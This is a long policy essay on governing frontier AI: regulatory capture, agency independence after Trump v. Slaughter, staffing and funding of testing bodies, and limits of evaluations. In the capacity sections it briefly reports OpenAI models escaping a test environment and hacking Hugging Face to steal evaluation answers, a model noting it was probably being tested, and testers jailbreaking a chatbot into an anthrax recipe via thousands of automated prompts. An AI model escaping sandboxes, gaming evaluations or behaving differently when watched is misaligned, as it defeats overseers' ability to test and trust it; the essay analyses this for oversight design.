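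Testing laws can favor large companies because compliance costs don't grow in proportion to sales. If meeting a testing law cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but only about 0.03% for Anthropic, which in August was on course for $65 billion a year. Even a rule that makes the public safer can favor large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, which large, established firms can afford much more easily than small ones.

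Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that the company tries to write proposals that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones. He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and that the testing Anthropic has recommended to the White House would be tougher for frontier models than for those behind them. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) largely agreed with him, noting that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is a little generous, since a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier laboratory.

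A company's concern about AI is more likely to be sincere, rather than strategic, if its leaders held it before they could profit from it. Amodei, for example, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. It is also some evidence of sincerity if a company still wants regulation after regulation has hurt it. Anthropic still wanted binding rules after the Fable 5 episode, which counts in its favour, although a company that has suffered from arbitrary treatment might also want predictable rules for selfish reasons.

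It also matters whether a company asks for the same thing in private as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. Outsiders could check this if lawmakers and agencies published the drafts and comments that companies send them.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for Anthropic. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the largest AI companies except Anthropic signed a letter supporting these models, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang organised. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models. But published weights can't be recalled, so a law that relies on withdrawing models will favour companies with closed ones, whatever its supporters intend. Anthropic could answer the charge by proposing a separate test that open models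 must pass before publication and that a well-funded challenger could realistically meet.

The critics have commercial interests of their own. Sacks is a technology investor, and Gomez sells models that compete with Anthropic's. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them doubted that developers need regulation to keep out competitors when a single training run can cost a billion dollars. The leading developers also disagree about strict rules, since Meta rejects review before release.

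Sacks is right that sincerity doesn't settle the matter, because a sincere company can still propose a rule that protects it. A rule is better judged by its effect on a challenger. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds protect small firms well. The companies' planned standards authority deserves more suspicion, because a challenger's competitors would write the rules.

Groups other than AI companies may also try to capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies could use the regulator to protect their own work from AI. A narrow mandate is a good defence, because an agency allowed to act only against catastrophic risks has no power to ban an AI model for giving cheap legal advice.

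### Separating the standards from the money

Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three parts and pay for each differently.

| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defining "safe" and "tested" | A neutral standards process | No AI company money at all |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Evaluating models | Institutions with a record of public service, for example RAND with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Multi-year company commitments, tied to access |

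The plan would direct the companies' money to where it can do the least harm, such as better testing software. A developer that pays for this software would get no say in what counts as a pass. The plan would also put the funding and access a company provides into a single agreement lasting several years, so the company couldn't quietly end either one after a bad report. The agreement would include models that only the company's own staff use.

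The split is less clear than it looks in the table. People who build a measuring tool influence what it measures, and tests that the companies paid for might cover cyberattacks thoroughly but barely cover models escaping their test environments. Evaluators should therefore be free to use other tools. Neutral money is also scarce. The government gives CAISI little funding, and two of the largest private donors to AI safety work, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. A law that bars industry money from standard-setting would have to specify whether their donations count as industry money.

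A pooled levy is the simplest way to pay evaluators. Every developer pays into a common fund at a rate set by law, and a public body chooses the evaluators and pays them. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a version of this, with good results. As with Thomas's levy on computing, no single developer could punish a critical evaluator by withholding money, though the companies could still lobby together for a lower rate.

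An independent majority on the board helps only if its members are independent in practice. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities. A professor who consults for Google, or a retired official with shares in Nvidia, might count as a public member unless the rules forbid it. The statute should exclude anyone with recent income from a developer or its main suppliers, and require the others to publish their holdings. Even a board without conflicts of interest will rely on its staff, who may rely on the companies for information, so the agency also needs independent testing.

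### Waiting periods

Officials who hope to work for a company may treat it gently. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts inflated their ratings of companies they later joined. But the prospect of a good job can also make officials tougher, by giving them a reason to show their skill. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC trial lawyers and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, although lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

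The difference may come from who does the hiring. A law firm wants a lawyer who knows how to win, while a company rated by a credit analyst benefits directly from a generous rating. An AI tester is more like the credit analyst, so the rule should be strictest for testers who want to join a developer they have just examined.

In American bank supervision, a senior examiner who has overseen a particular bank can't work for it for one year after leaving the supervisor. An AI agency could apply the same rule to evaluators who work inside a developer. Existing federal restrictions cover government employees but not the staff of METR or a private standards authority, so either a legislature would have to extend them or companies would have to accept them by contract.

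A long wait would make hiring difficult, because few good AI engineers would accept a job that barred them from the whole field afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues propose combining conflict rules with scholarships and stable careers, so that evaluation becomes a profession. An agency could also pay former staff while they wait. If 20 testers left each year and each received $300,000 during the wait, this would cost $6 million a year, more than half of CAISI's current allocation. A cheaper rule would last one year and cover only the developers a tester had personally examined in the previous two years.

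Officials who come from the industry need rules too. An agency that refused to hire former OpenAI engineers would lose some of the people who best understand the models. It can hire them, require them to sell their shares, and keep them off OpenAI's cases for a year or two. Shares in a private company may be difficult to sell, so the agency might have to keep some new staff off their old employer's cases for longer.

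## Independence from the government of the day

An agency that no company can influence may still do whatever the president wants. Lawmakers usually guard against this with a fixed term for the agency's head, a rule against dismissing the head without good cause, and an income that doesn't depend on the yearly budget. CAISI has none of these protections. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

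Formal protections don't guarantee independence in practice. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, had a fixed term on its board, and the law protected him from dismissal over interest rates. White House tapes show that President Richard Nixon still pressed him for easier money before the 1972 election. The Fed provided it, although economists disagree about how much the pressure mattered. The UK AI Security Institute has less formal protection, since it is part of a government department and ministers could reorganise it at any time. It has still shown some independence by publishing its test scores and reporting the harm that its own tests caused. Publishing a finding that embarrassed a minister would be stronger evidence.

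### What a test result is worth to a politician

A politician can use an AI agency to favour, punish or enlist a company without anyone falsifying a score. An agency with CAISI's budget can't test everything at once, so an official can favour one company by having its model tested first and punish a rival by asking for another round of tests. The official can also publish a good result and classify a bad one.

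The government's own use of a company's AI could also threaten the testers' independence, though less obviously. In May 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements to use eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Commanders who rely on a model won't welcome a finding that it deceives its users, and they might press the testers to keep quiet. A developer waiting for a test result might also accept military terms that it would otherwise refuse.

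### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has traditionally used independent commissions to limit the president's control over regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), created in 1914, has five members with seven-year terms. By law, the president could dismiss a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

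On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and that they stay answerable to him only if he can dismiss them. He concluded that Congress can't protect officials who exercise executive power from dismissal. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the FTC.

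The Court counted three of the FTC's activities as executive power: making rules that bind companies, investigating companies and judging their cases in-house, and suing in federal court. Most of the stronger 2026 proposals for AI would give an agency at least one of these powers. A president could dismiss the head of such an agency over a single test result. The ruling matters less for the FRONTIER Act, which would give its powers to the Secretary of Commerce and an Under Secretary, who already work for the president.

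The Court left several exceptions open. One is the Federal Reserve, which the Court addressed separately that day in *Trump v. Cook*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads that decision as upholding the Fed governors' protection from dismissal. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* describes it more narrowly, as a refusal to suspend an order that had put a dismissed governor back in office. Under either reading, an AI agency would struggle to claim the same treatment. There is a good policy reason to keep both interest rates and safety tests out of the control of a president facing an election, but the Court relied on the Fed's resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI agency has no comparable predecessor.

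The judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, may also keep their protection. So may "inferior officers", whom an agency head appoints and supervises. An AI agency's chief of testing might be one. The most useful exception for AI is for bodies that only investigate and inform. The Supreme Court noted that such work may count as helping Congress, and that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it.

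### What Congress can still build

Congress could set up a testing body within the legislative branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be fired by the president. The body could test models and publish the results, but it couldn't fine a developer or halt a release, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. If a company refused to hand over a model, the body would probably need help from the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Committee chairmen would replace the president as the main source of political pressure. The majority in *Slaughter* made a similar point, that independent agencies often end up deferring to Congress.

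For an agency inside the executive branch, the Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or more than a bare majority, to act. Suppose an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act. The president would need at least one vote from the other party. But he could also dismiss both of that party's members, leaving the commission unable to act. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 after Trump dismissed board member Gwynne Wilcox.

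The effect of an empty commission depends on whether models need its approval before release. If companies can release any model the commission hasn't blocked, a president who wants a model released only has to empty the seats. If every model needs approval, emptying the seats would stop all developers from releasing new models, and the companies would soon demand new appointments.

Procedural rules may be more reliable. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A statute could require an AI agency to publish each finding within 30 days, send it to Congress at the same time, and keep a record of every conversation with the White House about a particular model. The president could still fire the agency's head but couldn't lawfully suppress the finding.

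Congress should also be careful about which powers it grants, because it may not be able to take them back. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in his concurring opinion that a president would probably veto a law that took power away from agencies he now controls. An expiry date, like the nine-year limit in ARI's plan, avoids this problem because the powers end unless Congress votes to renew them.

The ruling concerns the president's control of federal officials, so it does not apply to state regulators. New York's AI office answers to the state's own government, so if a president silenced CAISI, New York would still have a regulator. The FRONTIER Act's restrictions on state law would weaken that safeguard.

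### CAISI's staff and the White House

In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, two former government officials said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

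A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the official explanation that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before.

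The coordination argument has some merit. During the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 episodes, different parts of the government were restricting models at the same time. Testers who are present when officials make decisions can also correct mistaken claims about what a model can do. But the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Without the reports, outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what the White House did in response.

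The informality makes this worse. If no document sets out who may instruct the testers, a tester who gets a call about one company's model can't easily tell whether the call is a question or an order. Congress would also have no paperwork to request.

The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and it promised continued American leadership.

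### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on social media on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists among the other members FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

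The Force coordinates federal policy and consults companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day that Trump did not say what powers the Force would have. By early December it had persuaded six companies to accept dates for their voluntary promises under the White House accord, as Stan reported. Nothing made public so far lets the Force demand a document, test a model or fine a developer.

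But the Force's members have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate AI companies and sue them, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss him if he declines to. Michael's department buys the companies' products. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models fall under the June order on testing. If a company turns down a request from the Force, the people it refuses could therefore investigate it, buy from it or influence how the government classifies its next model.

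The Force was to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* has since described Wiles as the former chief of staff and as the person who had held the administration's AI policy together for eight months. An arrangement that depends on one official's authority can change suddenly when that official leaves, whereas a statute would still apply.

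### Trump's objection and Gadinis's answer

Trump's objection to an AI agency is that the country already has the only guardrail AI requires, which he described in a 14 September post as "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, treats the post as a warning in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He argues that after *Slaughter* the president would control any federal AI regulator. He applies this to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed cabinet agency, Senator John Thune's proposed office with power to block releases, and the Treasury's version of FINRA, each of which would ultimately rely on an official whom the president can fire.

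Gadinis would put the standards outside the government. He writes that AI companies already have safety frameworks, review committees and outside testers, but that nobody independent confirms they followed their own procedures. He wants a written standard and a corps of auditors to check companies against it, as in accounting.

The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in London in 1973 and ran it for a quarter of a century. Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no say over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

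This is a good model for writing technical standards, but politicians have influenced accountants too. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress told the head of FASB, the American accounting standards board, that Congress would relax a rule that was forcing banks to report large losses if the board didn't. FASB relaxed the rule three weeks later. Its standards matter mainly because the SEC makes public companies follow them, and the president can now dismiss the SEC's commissioners. An AI standards board would need similar backing from an agency the president controls.

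Gadinis's auditors would also check whether a company had met the standard. If it hadn't but still wanted to release its model, someone with legal authority would have to decide whether to block the release.

### A private board or an elected government

Thomas draws a similar lesson from *Slaughter* but keeps a government supervisor. Since any supervisor will now follow the party in power, he would choose one for its expertise and rely for independence on the private regulator's board, whose members the president couldn't dismiss. There would be no board to choose the first independent governors, so Thomas suggests that the statute name them or that a committee including politicians select them. A president with allies in Congress could therefore influence the board once, at the start.

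In an NPR interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Rebecca Slaughter argued that independence lets boards decide "on the merits, about the facts". Her argument is convincing for a question such as how long a filter withstands attack. It is less convincing for how much risk of an epidemic the public should accept in return for faster medical research, because experts have no special authority over that choice.

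The argument for leaving such choices to elected officials is that voters can remove those officials. When officials use power badly, Roberts wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Nobody can vote out the governors of a private regulator, and under Thomas's plan the companies' representatives would help choose even the independent governors. But voters can blame a president only for decisions they know about, so Roberts's argument is weak when the findings are secret. The Constitution also bars Trump from a third term, so voters have no direct way to fire him. Congress is also elected, so democratic legitimacy supports a statute at least as well as a president's instruction.

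Heron, the invented model with the leaky filter, illustrates both approaches. Suppose first that Northmere has repaired the filter and Heron has passed every test, but the president wants Heron stopped only because Northmere's chief executive has criticised him. If an agency head refused to sign the order, the president could replace them with someone who would. A private board would certify Heron, but the president could turn to export controls, as the administration did with Fable 5. The board couldn't prevent that, but it would have published a passing result that Northmere could show a court.

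The president's reason might also be legitimate. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's reactor safety commission found the country's nuclear plants fairly robust, but parliament still voted to close them all by the end of 2022. The politicians decided, without disputing the engineering, that the public shouldn't have to live with the remaining risk. The state later compensated some of the owners. A private board would have had no right to overrule parliament's vote. An American legislature could likewise decide to stop a model like Heron for reasons its safety tests don't cover, such as a sudden loss of jobs.

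Suppose the filter still leaks, Heron has failed, and the president wants Heron released because the military needs it. With an executive agency, he may not have to do anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, the Secretary of Commerce could decline to halt Heron. Thomas's board, by contrast, would refuse to certify it. Northmere could then appeal to the supervisor, whose head works for the president and could overturn the refusal. The president would probably still get his way, but only through a formal appeal, with the failed test on the record.

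In both cases the board slows the president down without stopping him, and most of its value comes from a test result he can't suppress. A public testing body could provide that too, if the law required it to publish its results. This suggests that independent testers should report what a model can do, and elected officials should decide what to do about it. The two jobs overlap somewhat, because testers who choose which dangers to look for are already judging what matters. The legislature should therefore list the dangers that testers must cover.

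Safeguards are needed more when a president wants a dangerous model released than when he wants a safe one blocked. A company whose safe model is blocked has a strong reason to sue. When officials allow a dangerous model through, the developer won't object, and American courts generally won't hear a case from a member of the public who can't show a particular injury. A statute could make up for this by requiring the president to sign any decision to release a model that has failed, state which finding he is overriding and why, and send the decision to Congress before the model goes on sale.

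## Capacity: staff, money, access and time

An agency can be independent of both the companies and the president and still know only what developers choose to tell it. Capacity is the ability to reach findings that the company doesn't control. That takes skilled staff, money for salaries and computing, access to the right version of a model, a secure place to run it, and valid tests. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another, since even excellent engineers can't find out how a company trained its model without seeing the records.

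### Staff and budgets

CAISI's appropriation was $10 million in 2026, as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That year it could also spend about half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Its headcount is harder to establish, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which suggests CAISI has around 30 people.

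The British figures below come from AISI itself, and the European headcount comes from Agence Europe. The European funding figure, from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, is older and isn't a yearly budget.

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Around 30 (estimate) | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, about $88 million |
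| EU AI Office | More than 140, including over 40 on AI safety | €46.5 million to start with |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | 6 | Unknown |

The European total is misleading because most of the office's staff do other work. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted only 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the combined staff of that unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71.

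The EU AI Office will get more staff, but perhaps not soon. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported an expansion of 38 people in July, while Politis describes about 40 posts that will open during 2027. If these are the same posts, the office will have to run its first investigations without them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

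The small size of CAISI, the American centre, may already be affecting its results. Transformer found that the accounts OpenAI published of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. This is weak evidence, since the companies decide what to list and CAISI may report some findings in secret. CAISI has talented staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, but a small team can examine only a few things at once.

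The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited version that ran basic evaluations, and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, before Mythos Preview appeared. A House bill would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

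IFP also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. That is a poor yardstick, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

### Competing for engineers

IFP's cost estimates use a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington and well below the roughly $1 million a year that Thomas gives for a strong AI engineer. Benefits, office space and administration bring IFP's estimate to about $350,000 per employee.

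The British institute pays most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, and the top figure is also worth about $195,000. It adds a technical allowance to an ordinary civil-service salary. The £145,000 consists of a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026. Without the allowance, the top salary would be about a tenth of Thomas's benchmark instead of a fifth.

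Some good people accept a fifth of the pay. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. The institute can offer them early access to several companies' models, which no developer can match. But an agency that depends on people accepting much lower pay may find recruiting harder as it grows.

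Hiring rules further limit who can apply. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, staff must be American citizens and work in person, and at the end of September 2026 the page listed all six of the centre's teams as "not hiring at this time". The British institute considers applicants of any nationality, but the security clearance for the advertised job normally requires five years' residence in the UK.

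Recruitment can also be slow. Applications to be the EU AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty some months later. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been appointed by August 2026.

### What testers can learn at each level of access

Whatever their skill, testers can answer only the questions their access allows. Heron, the invented model with the leaky filter, shows how much the answers differ:

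| Access | What testers could find out | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether a user can get past the filter | Whether Heron refuses because of the filter or because it doesn't know the answer |
| Version with reduced safeguards | How much Heron can help someone handle a dangerous virus | Earlier failures, and what Northmere did about them |
| Internal documents | That Heron failed its biological test in March | Anything the staff didn't write down |
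| Training records | Whether Heron saw the test questions in training, or earned rewards for hiding mistakes | What employees now use Heron for |
| Models used only internally | Whether Heron, or a successor no customer has seen, can escape its test environment | Models that Northmere hasn't disclosed |

The levels complement one another, because testers can't find leaks in a filter by testing a version without it. Governments get unfiltered versions more easily than training records. The Star reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are made, whereas the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if company engineers describe their methods in conversation but don't hand over the records. Such descriptions are useful, but testers can't check them without the records.

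European law goes further by letting the AI Office demand access to a model's source code as well as the model itself. A model's abilities come mostly from the numbers it learned in training, so the source code reveals less than one might expect. Before these powers took effect in August 2026, the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency instead, which would help officials prepare for cyberattacks but wouldn't by itself show the AI Office the model's other dangers.

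*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to study it. The paper proposes three levels of access, from using the model as a customer would, with minimal information, to full access to its internal workings, with comprehensive information. More access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also creates security problems and more work. Testers also need enough staff and time to use the access they get. For example, a six-person team that received 10,000 pages of training logs a week before release would not have time to study them.

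### Somewhere safe to run the model

Nguyen and colleagues point out that an agency that receives unreleased models from every frontier developer becomes one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It needs computers that can keep intruders out and, for some tests, are also cleared for secret information. For example, to judge a model's advice on nerve agents, testers may have to compare it with classified material.

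Khan notes that CAISI still needs arrangements for other agencies to send it such material, and clearances for the staff who would receive it. Without these, its testers can make little use of expertise held elsewhere in government.

A government laboratory must also keep the models it tests from escaping. In July 2026 two OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a test environment that the company had designed to be secure. A government laboratory faces the same problem with a smaller security staff, and the models it most needs to test are the ones most likely to escape.

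### Twenty releases a year

Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and the agency reviews each model for 30 days. That makes 600 days of review a year, or an average of about 1.6 reviews under way at a time (600 ÷ 365). Two teams, each reviewing one model at a time, would seem to be enough.

But models don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each review starts immediately, the number of reviews under way follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 1.64. Three or more reviews would then be under way on about 83 days a year, and four or more on about 31. Real releases may cluster more than that, because developers respond to one another's launches.

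Now suppose four models arrive on the same day. The two teams finish two of them by day 30. OpenAI's proposal lets a developer release its model if the agency misses the deadline, so the other two could be released untested. The teams could instead spend 15 days on each of the four, but then they would miss any flaw that takes 20 days to find.

Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead. An extra 30 days would let the same two teams finish all four models by day 60, but would delay two releases by a month.

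The agency could also hire more people. If a team has 12 members who each cost $350,000 a year, two teams cost $8.4 million and four cost $16.8 million. CAISI's appropriation would cover two, with little left for anything else. With four teams, nearly 60% of the reviewers would be free on an average day. They could use that time to write new tests and examine models in internal use, but a budget committee might see them as idle.

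Retesting repaired models adds to the load. If half the models fail and need a ten-day retest, the two teams are busy 96% of the time on average, and even a small cluster of releases creates a backlog. This estimate doesn't include testing any Chinese models.

When a missed deadline means automatic release, staffing determines which models the agency tests. A developer that wants to avoid a review can submit its model just after two rivals have submitted theirs. An administration that wants fewer reviews can leave vacancies unfilled, without changing the law or overruling a finding. Congress could make both tactics less useful by requiring developers to give two months' notice of a submission and by pausing the deadline when the agency has more models than teams. The pause would need a limit, or an agency with no staff could block releases forever.

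### What the tests can't settle

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It then can't show whether the next model is slightly better or far more dangerous. Saturation can happen quickly, as it did when the British institute's expert-level hacking tasks went from impossible for any model to mostly solved in about a year.

IFP assumes in its estimate that a test, once built, can run "for many years before needing major updates", which would free the people who wrote it for other work. That seems too optimistic for cyberattack tests, so even $84 million a year may be too little.

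Test scores are also less exact than they look, and evaluators often don't report the uncertainty. Suppose Heron answers 80 of 100 questions about dangerous viruses correctly. If the questions are a random sample of everything a tester might ask, Heron's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. If Northmere's safety framework sets its limit at 85%, this test hasn't shown that Heron is below it. NIST's guide AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse results, which would at least let readers see which conclusions the score supports.

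Checking how a model reached its answers can mean reading hundreds of pages of its written reasoning, as IFP notes, and this slow work falls to the agency's scarcest employees.

The hardest problem is that a model may detect a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. In early 2026 the evaluator Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found that the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic disclosed in its account of the model that Apollo gave no formal assessment because those experiments would have taken too long.

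OpenAI's two escaped models went further and hacked Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. If nobody had noticed the theft, the testers might have recorded an excellent score that didn't reflect the ability they meant to test.

Better access would help with this. Testers who can see a model's internal activity can look for signs that it has recognised a test, suppress those signs, and check whether its behaviour changes, which they can't do through the public interface alone. Nguyen and colleagues would also have a new standards body certify a company's continuing monitoring instead of one model's score on one day. The body would state that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Officials may dislike publishing this caveat, but reporting only that a model "passed" would mislead people more.

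### Ways to get more capacity

Of the remedies, higher pay makes an agency least dependent on the companies. Raising the salaries of 30 people from $195,200 to $500,000 would cost about $9 million a year before benefits, which is nearly CAISI's whole appropriation but less than a tenth of Obernolte's $100 million. OpenAI recommends the hiring powers that Congress gave the federal programme for subsidising chip factories, but Khan points out that these speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap. According to IFP, existing federal rules let NIST pay some senior researchers above the ordinary limit.

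A levy on developers or on computing would bring in money but would not raise the legal limit on salaries, so an agency could collect $100 million and still lose its best candidates. A statute would have to address both funding and the salary limit.

Extra computing would probably do less good than extra staff. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and IFP budgets only 8% of its staff and overhead costs for computing. Britain has been more generous, giving its institute priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. That helps with research, but the institute still needs people to choose the tests and read the results.

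Borrowed staff can start sooner than permanent ones. Thomas proposes that companies lend engineers to the committees that draft technical rules, and that permanent employees do the inspections. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, favours "tours of duty", in which experts work for the government temporarily.

The main drawback of secondment is turnover. If everyone stays for two years and needs six months to learn the job, a quarter of the staff are still learning it at any given time. Secondees also need conflict-of-interest rules, but they can still work on most cases. If the agency monitors five developers of equal size, for example, an engineer from OpenAI who can't work on OpenAI's cases can work on the other 80%.

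Borrowing staff from universities and other government agencies makes a monitoring agency less dependent on the companies. But IFP considers such loans a stopgap, and too small to support even its limited version of CAISI. The EU AI Office can appoint evaluators from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but Christoph warns that few people anywhere are qualified to assess frontier models.

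Congress is also considering a non-profit foundation to support NIST. The foundation could take money from companies and charities and pay for fellowships at CAISI. Companies could then be helping to pay the people who test their models, which would create a conflict of interest unless the foundation pools contributions or accepts only charitable money for the fellowships.

Agencies that share testing tools don't each have to build their own, and their results are easier to compare. The British institute, for example, gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The test questions, however, should stay secret, because a developer could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. If an agency runs a test on a company's computers to save money, the company may be able to see every question.

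The government could also do the assessments itself. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors, but Khan notes that such systems exist mainly because the government can't handle the volume. With only about five frontier developers, hiring government assessors might be quicker than building a new industry, and developers wouldn't be paying the people who judge them.

AI could relieve the shortage of staff. The Star describes British testers asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. Similar tools could read the hundreds of pages of reasoning that each evaluation produces. OpenAI also suggests using AI in independent assessments.

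But the best tools for this work are frontier models, which belong to the companies the agency is testing. A developer could cut off access or learn what the agency was looking for from its requests. A model might also overlook faults in a closely related model. An agency can reduce these risks by checking each company's model with a competitor's and by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers. Open models are some months behind closed ones, so this model would be less capable, but no company could switch it off. People would still have to check a sample of the results.

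## Who checks the checkers

Whoever checks a sample of an AI tool's results for mistakes can make mistakes too, or have a reason to overlook some. The same problem arises at every level of oversight. A developer tests its own model, an evaluator checks the developer, an agency checks the evaluator, and a legislature checks the agency. If every checker needs a checker, the chain never ends, because any new office added at the top needs one too.

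### Guardians who watch one another

If every guardian needs a guardian, the chain of oversight never ends. The economist Leonid Hurwicz addressed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He began with the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards a husband hires to watch his wife, and with Plato, who about five centuries earlier had thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need guarding. Hurwicz answered that guardians can watch one another in a loop, so nobody has to find a perfectly trustworthy one to put at the top.

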